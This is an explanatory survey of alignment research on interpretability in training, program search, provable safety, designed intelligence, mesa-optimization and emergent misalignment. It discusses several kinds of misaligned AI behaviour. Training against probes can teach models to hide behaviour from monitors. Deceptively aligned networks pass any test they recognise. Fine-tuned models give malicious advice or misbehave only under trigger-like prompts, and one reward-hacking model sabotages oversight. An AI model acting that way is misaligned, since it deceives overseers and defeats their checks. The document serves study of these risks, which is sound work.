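The first step is to split up the training update. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to find labelled features in the model's activity, then calculates how strongly the update pushes on each one. Suppose the update pushes the activity at one word by [0.4, 0.5]. If the "pirate speech" feature points along [1, 0] and has an activity of 3, its score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If "arithmetic" points along [0, 1] and has an activity of 2, its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Averaging each feature's scores over the text gives a list of what the model would learn from it. Goodfire's real list also included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

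The second step is to keep some of these changes and discard others. A builder could say "stop talking like a pirate", and a program would find the features whose labels match. Another language model, guided by written principles, could make such choices for every training example.

McGrath acknowledges that deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work. Suppose a model's tendency to use pirate words is *u* + *v*, both start at 0, and training on the text favors a total of 1. If the builder forbids any change to *u*, gradient descent raises *v* to 1 instead. The model talks like a pirate just as much, but the change no longer appears in *u*, the labeled part. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't describe the one that would handle the pirate example. He also admits that a builder could solve this case more simply, for instance by rewriting the text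 without the pirate speech.

### Training on the tool that does the checking

The problem with *u* and *v* illustrates, on a small scale, a general objection to using interpretability tools in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends some forms of the practice, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training that penalises whatever a detector finds favours good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that the detector misses.

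Selecting from an update seems open to the same objection. Builders can discard only what they can identify from the labels, so an unwanted lesson could easily survive in parts with a wrong label or none. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to recommend chocolate for soup, and it did so mostly through features for ordinary recipes. A filter that relied on labels would probably have failed to remove this behavior.

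The builder may also lose the tool as an independent check. If a tool finds no deception in a model whose training never used it, that is at least weak evidence that the model is honest. The same result is weaker evidence if training selected for models in which the tool finds no deception.

In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly. But when they made the probe's output part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

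Goodfire's reply has two parts. The first is that builders can connect the tool to the training in a safer way. If a probe reads the model in training, the model can earn a better score by changing its internal activity without changing its behaviour. Goodfire instead gives the model's text to a frozen copy of the original model, and the probe reads the copy. Training can then raise the score only by changing what the model writes. (It might still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy finds convincing.)

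In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights, to invent fewer facts. They had a larger model with web search check factual claims in Gemma's answers, then trained the probes on the results. One pair of probes finds claims and estimates whether they are false. When they flag a claim, Gemma can keep, withdraw or correct it. Two other probes grade the withdrawals and corrections, and these grades are the main part of the reward.

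The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Out of every 100 false claims that the original model would have made, the reduction breaks down roughly as follows:

| Why the false claim disappeared | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections earlier in the answer prevented later errors | 35 |
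| The model withdrew or corrected the claim | 13 |

So most of the benefit depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model, without the new training, made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims when the researchers monitored it in the same way and inserted the resulting corrections into the answer.

Goodfire's strongest evidence against the objection is that the probes still worked on the trained model. The company's post about the work, also called *Features as Rewards*, describes this as a first data point. The training lasted only about 360 steps, and the company tested its own method. More importantly, the experiment used probes to grade text, not to select parts of an update, so it doesn't show that the plan for the pirate example works.

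The second part of the reply is to use some tools for training and keep others for testing. Training tools have to be fast, but a builder can use slow, thorough ones for a single test before release. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and points out that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so if one of them fails on a model, the others might fail too.

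*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that critics should distinguish research on training with model internals from the use of such training in frontier models. That seems right, because a small experiment could test these methods without putting any important safety tool at risk. For example, a researcher could plant several habits in a small model's training data, label the features for only some of them, and see whether filtering the labelled ones made the others stronger or harder to find.

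### Searching for programs

Search can produce a computer program instead of a network. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in January 2024, and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, use language models to search for programs.

A user of AlphaEvolve describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any attempt. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to alter some of the better ones. The evaluator scores the new versions, the best go back into the population, and the cycle repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system can also preserve variety in properties such as program length, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores slightly higher.

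Researchers have used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and, as *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports, on data-centre scheduling and hardware circuit design. A computer can score the results of all these tasks, but choosing what to score can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

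The language model that suggests the changes is as opaque as any other, but a user doesn't have to trust it because they can examine the finished program.

Suppose a search produces a program that adds two numbers column by column, and carries into a column only if the two digits in the column to its right add up to more than 9. It gets 47 + 38 right, because 7 + 8 is more than 9. For 58 + 47, the units again give a carry, so the tens come to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. But the program checks only the 5 and the 4, doesn't carry into the hundreds, and answers 5 instead of 105. The fault appears when the tens digits add up to exactly 9 and the units carry, which is true of 4.5 per cent of pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A test of 20 random sums would miss it about 40 per cent of the time. Someone who reads the program and knows how carrying works could find the fault straight away and correct it by changing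 one line.

Reading a program can also teach people something new. FunSearch's developers reported that one of its programs revealed an unexpected symmetry, which they used to find better solutions to the same mathematical problem.

People can read every line of a program and still not know whether it always works. For example, one program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, repeating this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each step is easy to follow, but no one has proved that the program stops for every starting number. The short sorting program that finds the smallest number and moves it to a new list is no easier to read, but people have an argument that it always works. Program search can produce code without such an argument, and an evaluator that only runs tests doesn't score programs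 higher for having one.

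## Could builders specify the parts of a capable system in advance?

Builders who restrict a network's connections, or search for programs instead of weights, still have to wait and see what mechanism they get. Some researchers would rather specify a system's main parts, and how they affect one another, before anyone runs it. MIRI's abandoned 2018 programme had this aim. The more recent proposals all leave something to learning, but they differ in what that is.

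### A proof about a described world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

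Suppose an AI decides how much water to pump into a 100-litre tank each hour. According to the world model, households draw between 2 and 5 litres an hour. The specification requires the level at the end of each hour to be between 0 and 100 litres. If the tank starts at *L* litres and the AI adds *a*, it will end the hour with between *L* + *a* − 5 and *L* + *a* − 2. So the verifier has to show that, at every level from 0 to 100,

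5 − *L* ≤ *a* ≤ 102 − *L*

A controller passes this test if it adds 5 litres whenever the tank holds less than 50 litres and adds nothing otherwise. With this controller, every hour that starts at a safe level also ends at one, so the proof covers any number of hours.

The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only needs limits on how much the controller pumps. The proposal therefore requires people to describe the causal structure of the system's surroundings, but not of its thinking.

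The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 8 litres an hour, a tank that starts with 2 litres runs dry even after the controller adds 5. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a tank without a burst pipe. A critic commenting on Johannes Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence* argues that nobody can prove what a generally intelligent machine will do in the real world, because nobody will have encoded the real world in the proof system.

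That objection is much stronger for a general assistant than for a water tank. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Under the plan, AI would help experts write the world models and specifications, and a "gatekeeper" would let a trained system act only when a proof covered its actions. The intended uses included running electricity grids, for which engineers already have good mathematical models. People can specify a lot in advance when they can write down the rules, as they can for chess.

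### Reasoning in steps people can follow

The London start-up Conjecture wanted to control how its AI systems reasoned. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), two of its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposed systems that would solve problems roughly as people do. Users could then trust an answer because they could follow the reasoning behind it, and builders could know in advance what a system could not do. Leahy and Alfour called computation that nobody understands "magic", and wanted their systems to depend on it as little as possible.

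Language models could still carry out individual steps. For example, a program might use a language model to find the prices on an invoice, then add them with ordinary code. Anyone can read the order of the steps and rely on the addition. How the model reads the invoice is still opaque, but a person can check each price against the original. This approach works less well for a step such as "think of a promising hypothesis", because most of the ability is inside a single call to the model.

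Leahy and Alfour called their proposal naive. By December 2024 Conjecture was calling this line of work "cognitive software" and had published a roadmap for it, but the roadmap did not demonstrate that the approach works.

### Designing the part that learns

Mayer wants people to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of having gradient descent "grow" them. These algorithms would build a model of the world from experience, then use it to predict and plan. Only the world model would change while the system ran, which should make the system easier to reason about. Its builders would give it a narrow task with enormous consequences, such as uploading a human mind to a computer.

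He is working on how a system could find useful structure in what it observes. Some of this structure is in changes over time, where "grab object" can summarise many small movements, and some is within a single moment, where "tree" can summarise many details.

One commenter warned against explaining a mind by dividing it into faculties. Suppose an object-recognition faculty passes the shape of a sofa to a mathematical faculty, which works out how to turn it to fit through a doorway. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from, or how the wish not to damage the door affects the plan. Mayer agreed and said his main problem was how a mind constructs a world model.

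The critic who doubted proofs about the real world also thought machine learning already has the structure Mayer wants. People write the algorithm that learns and the algorithm that uses what was learned, and only the learned content is opaque. In a language model, gradient descent does the learning, running the network applies the result, and the weights hold the learned content.

The comparison is partly fair, but Mayer would have people design more of the system's thinking. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes using a mechanism that training had stored in its weights, and researchers had to discover that it was planning at all. In Mayer's system, people would have written the planner and would know where to find it.

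Another commenter argued that if people could design a planner that pursues whatever goal they give it, they also wouldn't have to rely on training, which selects for structures that already have a particular target. Someone replied that they agreed this would be an advance, but that builders would still have to predict how the system's goals would carry over to new situations.

The critic also worried that if Mayer succeeded, a well-designed system might need far less computing power than a language model, so many more people could run a dangerous one. Mayer agreed that this was a risk and said that anyone who had working code should try very hard not to leak it.

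### After the machine has read a book

Suppose designers build a machine and understand every part of it when they switch it on. Once it reads a book, it contains ideas they didn't put there, and it may act on those ideas. After it has read a million books, most of its behaviour may depend on what its learning algorithm has found. The designers chose the machine's architecture without using a search, but the machine still searches for explanations and plans.

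Mayer's critic presented this as a dilemma. If programmers have to write facts such as "tires are black" into the code, they will never finish. If the machine learns these facts from unlabelled data, it will end up with a giant store of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The machine's goals would refer to the same entries, so its builders would have trouble telling what those goals were.

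Mayer replied that even this would be a lot of progress, because people don't currently know how a neural network's knowledge is organised. He added that the trigonometric method some networks use for modular addition is harder to follow than the obvious Python program. The critic answered that the Python program is easy to read because it contains no unlabelled numbers, and that no machine could do real-world tasks without them. He compared an image classifier that has 100 million weights with one that has 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names, and said the Python would be only slightly easier to understand.

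Mayer's more promising reply is that builders might not need to read the world model if they understand the algorithms that create and use it. A rule against "goto", an instruction that makes a program jump to another line, makes code easier to follow whatever the code is for. Builders might similarly be able to design a learning algorithm that only produces world models with certain properties. They could also restrict the planner. A programmer who knows how a chess program generates moves can prevent it from considering a queen sacrifice, even without understanding how it judges positions.

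The chess rule is easy to write because the programmer has already defined "queen". Mayer suggests restricting a planner to the fewest concepts it needs for its task, which for many tasks would leave it unable to think about manipulating people. But an algorithm that can learn about cars by watching a street will also learn about people, and to remove its concepts about people, its builders would have to find them among many unlabelled concepts. The restriction might also fail to exclude these concepts because the task could require them. The critic argues that the best way to design a better solar cell could include manipulating people to get more resources for experiments.

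Builders could also limit how many steps ahead the system plans. With 10 possible actions at each step, a planner that looks three steps ahead has 1,000 sequences to consider, and one that looks five steps ahead has 100,000. The limit clearly reduces the amount of search, but nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and it might need fewer than the plan the builders wanted.

### Competence without a short description

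*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The post's prologue imagines a mature science of alignment whose practitioners would know what every part of the brain does and could write code to do the same work. A commenter on the post thinks there is no such code to find, because competence consists mostly of a huge number of particular facts and habits.

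He starts with rule-based AI. Suppose a robot has perfect rules for solving problems and someone asks it to fetch milk from the fridge. The rules apply to symbols such as "stairs" and "fridge", but the robot receives raw images. He argues that nobody could write rules for converting every possible image into the right symbols.

His other main example compares TeX, a typesetting program, with Microsoft Word. By his rough figures, TeX has between 15,000 and 150,000 lines of code, while Microsoft Windows and Office together have about 400 million. TeX can be compact because its users have to learn its rules, whereas Word has to handle almost anything people put anywhere on a page. An intelligent machine has the same problem as Word, because the world doesn't follow a convenient set of rules either. He suspects that the only short description of such a machine is of how it learns, which is by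 a gradient search over an architecture trained to predict its data.

The comparison isn't precise, since Windows does much more than TeX. But some knowledge can't be shortened. A random eight-digit telephone number takes about 26.6 binary digits to store, so a million of them take about 27 million, and no theory would reduce that. The school method of addition, however, can replace a table of a million sums. The dispute is largely over how much of intelligence can be shortened in this way.

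Another commenter pointed out that researchers have found clean mathematical structures inside messy networks, such as the one GPT-2 uses for days of the week. The first commenter agreed that people can understand individual phenomena like this, but did not accept that they could have built the whole system in a much more readable way. If a network's organising principle takes 500 million numbers to state, no readable set of sentences will express it.

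A third commenter drew the opposite conclusion from Word, and argued that programmers could build it only because it relies on a few simple, recurring abstractions, such as parsers, which break text into its grammatical parts. Most of the awkward detail matters only locally, so someone who understands the abstractions and the details near the part they want to change can make the program do almost anything. The commenter agreed that language models are different for now, because people can't write one by hand or understand an arbitrary section of it.

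Several models use circles to represent numbers, which suggests that trained networks, like Microsoft Word's code, have some repeated abstractions. But Word's programmers named their abstractions and defined their boundaries, whereas researchers have to find a network's abstractions and show that the network uses them.

The argument about length also doesn't show that learned knowledge has to be opaque. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, but people can look up a number in it because every entry has a name. A designed system might similarly store a vast amount of knowledge in a form that people could consult, even if no one could hold it all in mind. It would be harder to predict what the system will do when it combines thousands of entries.

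### One architecture, tested part by part

In *Where Cognition Lives* (August 2026), Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues at the University of Almería reported an experiment on which parts of a system people need to specify. They built small models with 4 to 6 million weights. Each had a transformer, a block that could repeat its computation up to 24 times, a mechanism for deciding when to stop, and components for controlling effort. The models had to combine a series of rearrangements of five items and give the final order.

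The main comparisons used 12 trained models and 16,000 problems. A random 15 per cent of the problems counted eight times as much as the others. These important problems therefore made up 1.2/(1.2 + 0.85), or about 59 per cent, of the maximum score of 1, so it was worth using more computation on them.

| Function | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Solving the problems | Training produced it |
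| Deciding when to stop | Training produced it, but matching the effort to each problem added only 0.0011 |
| Spending more effort on important problems | Training didn't produce it, and an explicit formula added 0.151 |
| Anticipating harder problems | Even perfect use of past problems would have added at most 0.001 |
| Regulating effort | A designed component worked, but a learned one did at least as well |

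The researchers had good evidence that the repeated block solved the problems. On one version of the task, they moved the internal state from one problem into another partway through, and the answer followed the transplanted state 83 to 92 per cent of the time.

Training didn't teach the models to favour important problems, even when the researchers connected a nearly perfect detector of importance to the stopping mechanism. They then chose the number of steps, *n*, with a formula:

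choose the *n* that maximises *s* × *p*(*n*) − *λn*

Here *s* is the problem's importance, *p*(*n*) is the estimated chance of solving it in *n* steps, and *λ* is the penalty for each step. Suppose *λ* is 0.15 and the chance is 0.4 after 3 steps, 0.6 after 5 and 0.7 after 8. For a problem of importance 1, the formula gives −0.05 for 3 steps, −0.15 for 5 and −0.5 for 8, so 3 steps is best. For importance 8, the values are 2.75, 4.05 and 4.4, so 8 steps is best.

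This raised the average score to 0.698, from 0.546 when effort depended only on difficulty. A version that was told each problem's true importance scored the same. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues say the match is "partly by construction", because their detector identified importance perfectly. The learned estimate of success was a more substantial achievement. A hand-written rule without it scored about 0.06 less. The best version therefore combined a human-specified decision rule with estimates learned from data.

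In the experiment, a problem's importance was also unrelated to its content. The models could answer correctly without information about importance, and training removed some of that information from their internal state. The training loss in the main experiments didn't take importance into account either, so it isn't very surprising that the models didn't use it. In an exploratory test, the researchers gave important problems more weight in the loss, and the models got worse at those problems, scoring 0.786 instead of 0.931. The researchers didn't test cases where importance depends on content, as it often does outside the laboratory. For example, a medical question about chest pain is important because of its subject.

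The stopping result shows how easily researchers can credit a mechanism with a gain that came from something else. Models that set their own stopping point scored 0.921, which appeared far better than the formula's 0.698. But their answers came from a weighted blend of their states at different steps, while the answers in the other tests came from a single state. The researchers then used the blend in every test and gave each problem the stopping pattern from a different problem. The score fell by only 0.0011, so fitting the stopping point to each problem had added almost nothing.

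The component designed to regulate effort was a small system of equations inspired by how chemicals adjust brain activity. It did not clearly outperform a learned network given the same information, but it came with mathematical conditions for stability. A builder might still choose it for that reason, though proving the regulator stable doesn't show that the whole model reasons correctly.

The researchers also tested explicit allocation on Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights. The model had to follow a chain of letter pairs from one letter to another and count the steps, without knowing the distance in advance. Taking importance into account added 0.131 to the score on this task, compared with 0.019 on arithmetic problems where the amount of work was visible. The researchers worked this out by cutting off recorded answers at different lengths, so Qwen didn't make the allocation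 decisions itself.

Their small architecture had failed when they first tried it on the letter task. The plain transformer learned to look up the pairs within about 15,000 training steps, but with the repeated block attached it was still performing at chance after 30,000. The two runs differed in one other way, so the block may not fully explain the failure. Still, the task needed both the transformer and the block, and the block seems to have stopped the transformer from learning.

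## What does understanding change before a system solves hard problems?

Builders who can't specify a system's parts in advance can still test it on problems with known answers and release it if it does well. The main argument for understanding it first is that good test results are weak evidence of how it will do on kinds of problems nobody has tried, and people want powerful AI largely for such problems.

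### What a passed test leaves open

The argument runs as follows:

- Tests check a system's behaviour only on the cases that someone tries.
- Several different mechanisms can give the right answer in all of those cases.
- These mechanisms can give different answers in new cases.
- Hard problems, the ones people haven't yet solved, are new cases.

A builder can't tell from test results alone how a system will handle hard problems, but may be able to work it out if they also know the system's mechanism.

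Suppose two adding machines correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries, and the other adds column by column and carries. A tester could try all 10,000 sums without finding any difference. If someone then enters 100 + 1, the carrying machine answers 101, but the other machine's table has no entry for it. Looking inside the machines would have revealed this difference beforehand.

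A trained network can be worse than the table because it produces an answer for every input, even where it has learned nothing useful. The single-stage sorting networks did this on longer lists.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for generally intelligent systems in wide use. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well, and some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways.

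The argument shows only that different mechanisms can give different answers on new cases. Two programmers may write the carrying method differently and still build machines that always give the same answers. A new problem may also be no different from old ones in any way that matters. Perhaps nobody has ever added 48,213 and 90,776, but the carrying machine handles that sum like any other.

For some hard problems, people can also check an answer they couldn't have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with a single multiplication, however the machine found the numbers. No such check exists for a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals. The argument therefore matters most for problems where people could discover that an answer was wrong only by acting on it.

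### When training also sets the goal

The adding machine with the table fails because it has no answer, but a system that makes plans could also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how this might happen. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches through possible weights, and it might find a network that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The builders write the objective that gradient descent uses, but nobody writes the network's own objective, which comes from training that favours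 objectives leading to good scores.

In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn the same points in training. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the object. The second agent still navigates well, so making it more capable would only make it reach the wrong place more reliably.

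Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a network has learned what its training rewards and does it only to serve some other goal. Such a network could pass any test it recognised as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail test shows that recognising a test can affect what a model does, but it doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal.

MIRI's 2018 post compared training with evolution. Evolution selected genomes for how well they spread, but it produced brains that pursued things that had only correlated with spreading genes. People now find ever better ways to get what they want, such as ice cream, video games and birth control, even when this means having fewer children. MIRI feared that developers would reach AGI through a great deal of gradient descent and then find it pursuing something very different from what they had trained it to do.

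Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison but don't expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as a proof of possibility. It shows that a search can produce a planner whose aims differ from the standard the search applied, but not how likely this is in a neural network. Evolution couldn't look ahead, whereas builders can add blue doors to the mazes as soon as someone thinks of them. Genes also affect behaviour indirectly, through a brain that keeps learning throughout life, while gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. These differences give builders more control than evolution had, but only over the mismatches they anticipate. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimizers were very poorly understood.

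### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments since 2025 have shown that training can teach a model far more than its builders intended. That year, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

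In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether emergent misalignment was specific to training on code. They used GPT-4o to write about 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning a model on one kind of answer, they asked it 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

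Training on wrong answers in any of the areas made the models broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about car maintenance began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, but the misalignment still appeared in many areas.

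They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models' activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active also responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

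Their explanation resembles the red-door example. During its original training, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious character" fit the new training examples, but a malicious character also recommends robbing banks. If this is right, someone might have expected the result if they understood how the model represents characters, but not if they thought of the training as a lesson about cars.

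In one case, internal evidence of misalignment appeared before it showed up in tests. When 5 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the models still scored zero on the misalignment tests. The score rose above zero when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the training data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. However, Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in models that misbehaved openly.

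### Misbehaviour that depends on the question

A score of zero can also reflect the choice of questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked eight general questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With 20 per cent insecure code, the results were:

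| How the researchers asked | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Answer as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |

Without the instruction, the models stayed below these levels even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code.

In another experiment, the training examples were recipes. The fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients and the others were normal. When 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

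These results also raise doubts about apparent cures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on secure code for only 35 steps, with four examples in each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Their models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a question resembled the code they had been trained on. Secure code may work better than conversation because it covers the situation that sets off the misbehaviour, but a low score on the standard questions doesn't show that it worked better.

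The experiments strongly support the claim that two models can agree on one set of questions and differ on another, but they provide much less evidence about learned goals. A model can write about robbing a bank without having that goal, and nobody showed that these models pursued a stable aim across tasks. The researchers also chose training examples they knew were bad. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

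### The case for trial and error

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through testing. Dubiński and colleagues found its hidden form by asking questions that resembled the training data, without needing to examine any features. Their work therefore also supports the view that builders should test a system in as many ways as they can, correct what they find and test again.

History offers some support for this view. People built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and surgeons have used ether since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) adds that trial and error led to aeroplanes, which then helped motivate the theory of flight. Machine learning has also progressed with very little theory of how a network's structure determines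 its behaviour on new inputs, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept.

Statistics can also give some assurance without any knowledge of the mechanism. If a system passes *n* tests drawn at random from the cases it will face, people can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of those cases. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1 per cent. This works only if the tests are sampled in this way. For example, ten thousand correct sums with numbers up to 99 give no upper limit for a machine's error rate with larger numbers.

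In their reply, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the history of steam engines. As engineers built engines with higher pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and the British and French governments investigated. Engineers then needed thermodynamics to make the engines safe. Advanced AI may similarly create conditions far outside its training data.

The same history shows why trial and error worked for as long as it did. A boiler that exploded killed the people nearby, but other engineers could study the wreck and build a stronger one. An anaesthetist watches each patient, can adjust the dose, and will treat many similar patients later. Trial and error requires people to notice an error and survive it, still able to try again. If an AI system solves a problem that nobody else can, people may not notice an error in its answer. They will get no second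 attempt if the error kills everyone or gives an AI system control that they can't take back.

Even a small risk of this kind adds up. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing an error people can't recover from. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. People can't reduce this risk by learning from such an error, because they wouldn't recover from the first one.

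This reply depends on whether AI systems will make such errors, which people dispute. Builders may first see serious faults in milder forms in weaker systems, as they did with emergent misalignment. If so, they can learn a good deal from errors they survive. But testing weaker systems can't rule out a fault that appears only when a system is capable enough to do enormous damage.

The same problem affects research that tries to understand systems first, because a stronger system may not work like the weaker one that people studied. Emergent misalignment has at least appeared in fairly large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made four families of models less aligned, including Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. There is also some evidence from Simon and colleagues that the internal representations of different networks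 become more alike as the networks get bigger and better, though this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy, since a short period of fine-tuning probably leaves most of a model's features intact. Longer training might change more of those features.

Another objection is that better understanding would help developers build more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Simon and colleagues do want their theory to speed up training and improve performance for the same data and computation. One answer is that developers can already measure progress quickly by watching test scores, so they need understanding less for improving capability than for predicting what will happen in cases they can't test. This is probably true of knowledge about individual mechanisms, but it is a weaker defence of research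 on training, where theory has already made large models cheaper to tune.

### Predicting what training will produce

Builders might not have to examine every finished network if they understood the search well enough to predict what it would find. Simon and colleagues call the science they hope for "learning mechanics". They point out that nothing about training is hidden and researchers can record every weight at every step. Prediction is difficult because the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule interact in very complicated ways.

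Researchers can already predict some useful quantities. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a large network is expensive. The theory separates the rate into two parts:

learning rate = *η*₀ × width^*c*

Researchers can calculate the exponent *c*, so they only have to find *η*₀ by experiment, which they can do on a small network. Suppose *c* is −1 and the best rate for a network 256 units wide is 0.008. A network 4,096 units wide is 16 times as wide, so its rate should be 0.008/16 = 0.0005. The theory describes what happens as width grows without limit, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

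A builder can't tell from a good learning rate which mechanism the network will learn. Simon and colleagues list several basic open problems, such as how to define a feature mathematically and in what sense differently trained models learn the same representations. They expect researchers to solve them within about ten years. For now, theorists can say much more about how the error changes during training than about whether a network will learn to carry when it adds numbers.

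Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a theory that comes closer to that question. Singular learning theory describes how the amount of data affects the choice between a simple solution that is slightly wrong and a complicated one that is right. Ignoring smaller terms, the simple solution is more probable as long as

*n*/log *n* < (extra complexity of the right solution)/(extra error of the simple solution)

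where *n* is the number of examples and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the right solution has 10 more units of complexity, as the theory measures it, and the simple one has an extra error of 0.01 per example. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the simple solution is more probable until there are about 9,100 examples. So even data that clearly favour the intended behaviour can lead to a simpler substitute if there aren't enough of them.

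This result is about Bayesian inference, which considers all possible settings of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Experiments suggest that the two sometimes behave alike. In work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, small transformers first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one. The simpler solution generalised, but the networks ended up memorising. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution the builders wanted.

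Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, studies language models as they train. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compares a finished network to an organism whose features may be left over from an earlier stage. For example, many image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers stop these neurons from forming, though someone who looked only at the finished network might think it needed them.

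Saphra and her colleagues also found that an internal structure appeared in a language model just before it rapidly improved at some difficult grammar. The timing is evidence that the two are connected. Stronger evidence comes from training the same model many times with different random starting weights and checking whether the structure and the ability appear together. Researchers can rarely do this with frontier models, because companies seldom release versions from the middle of training and even more rarely release several complete runs.

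Random variation also limits prediction. Networks trained to sort learned different methods even when their settings were identical, so someone who understood the settings perfectly might still be able to predict only the odds of each method. But a small change to the typical size of the starting weights made every network learn the same method, so builders might do better to look for settings that make the outcome they want nearly certain.

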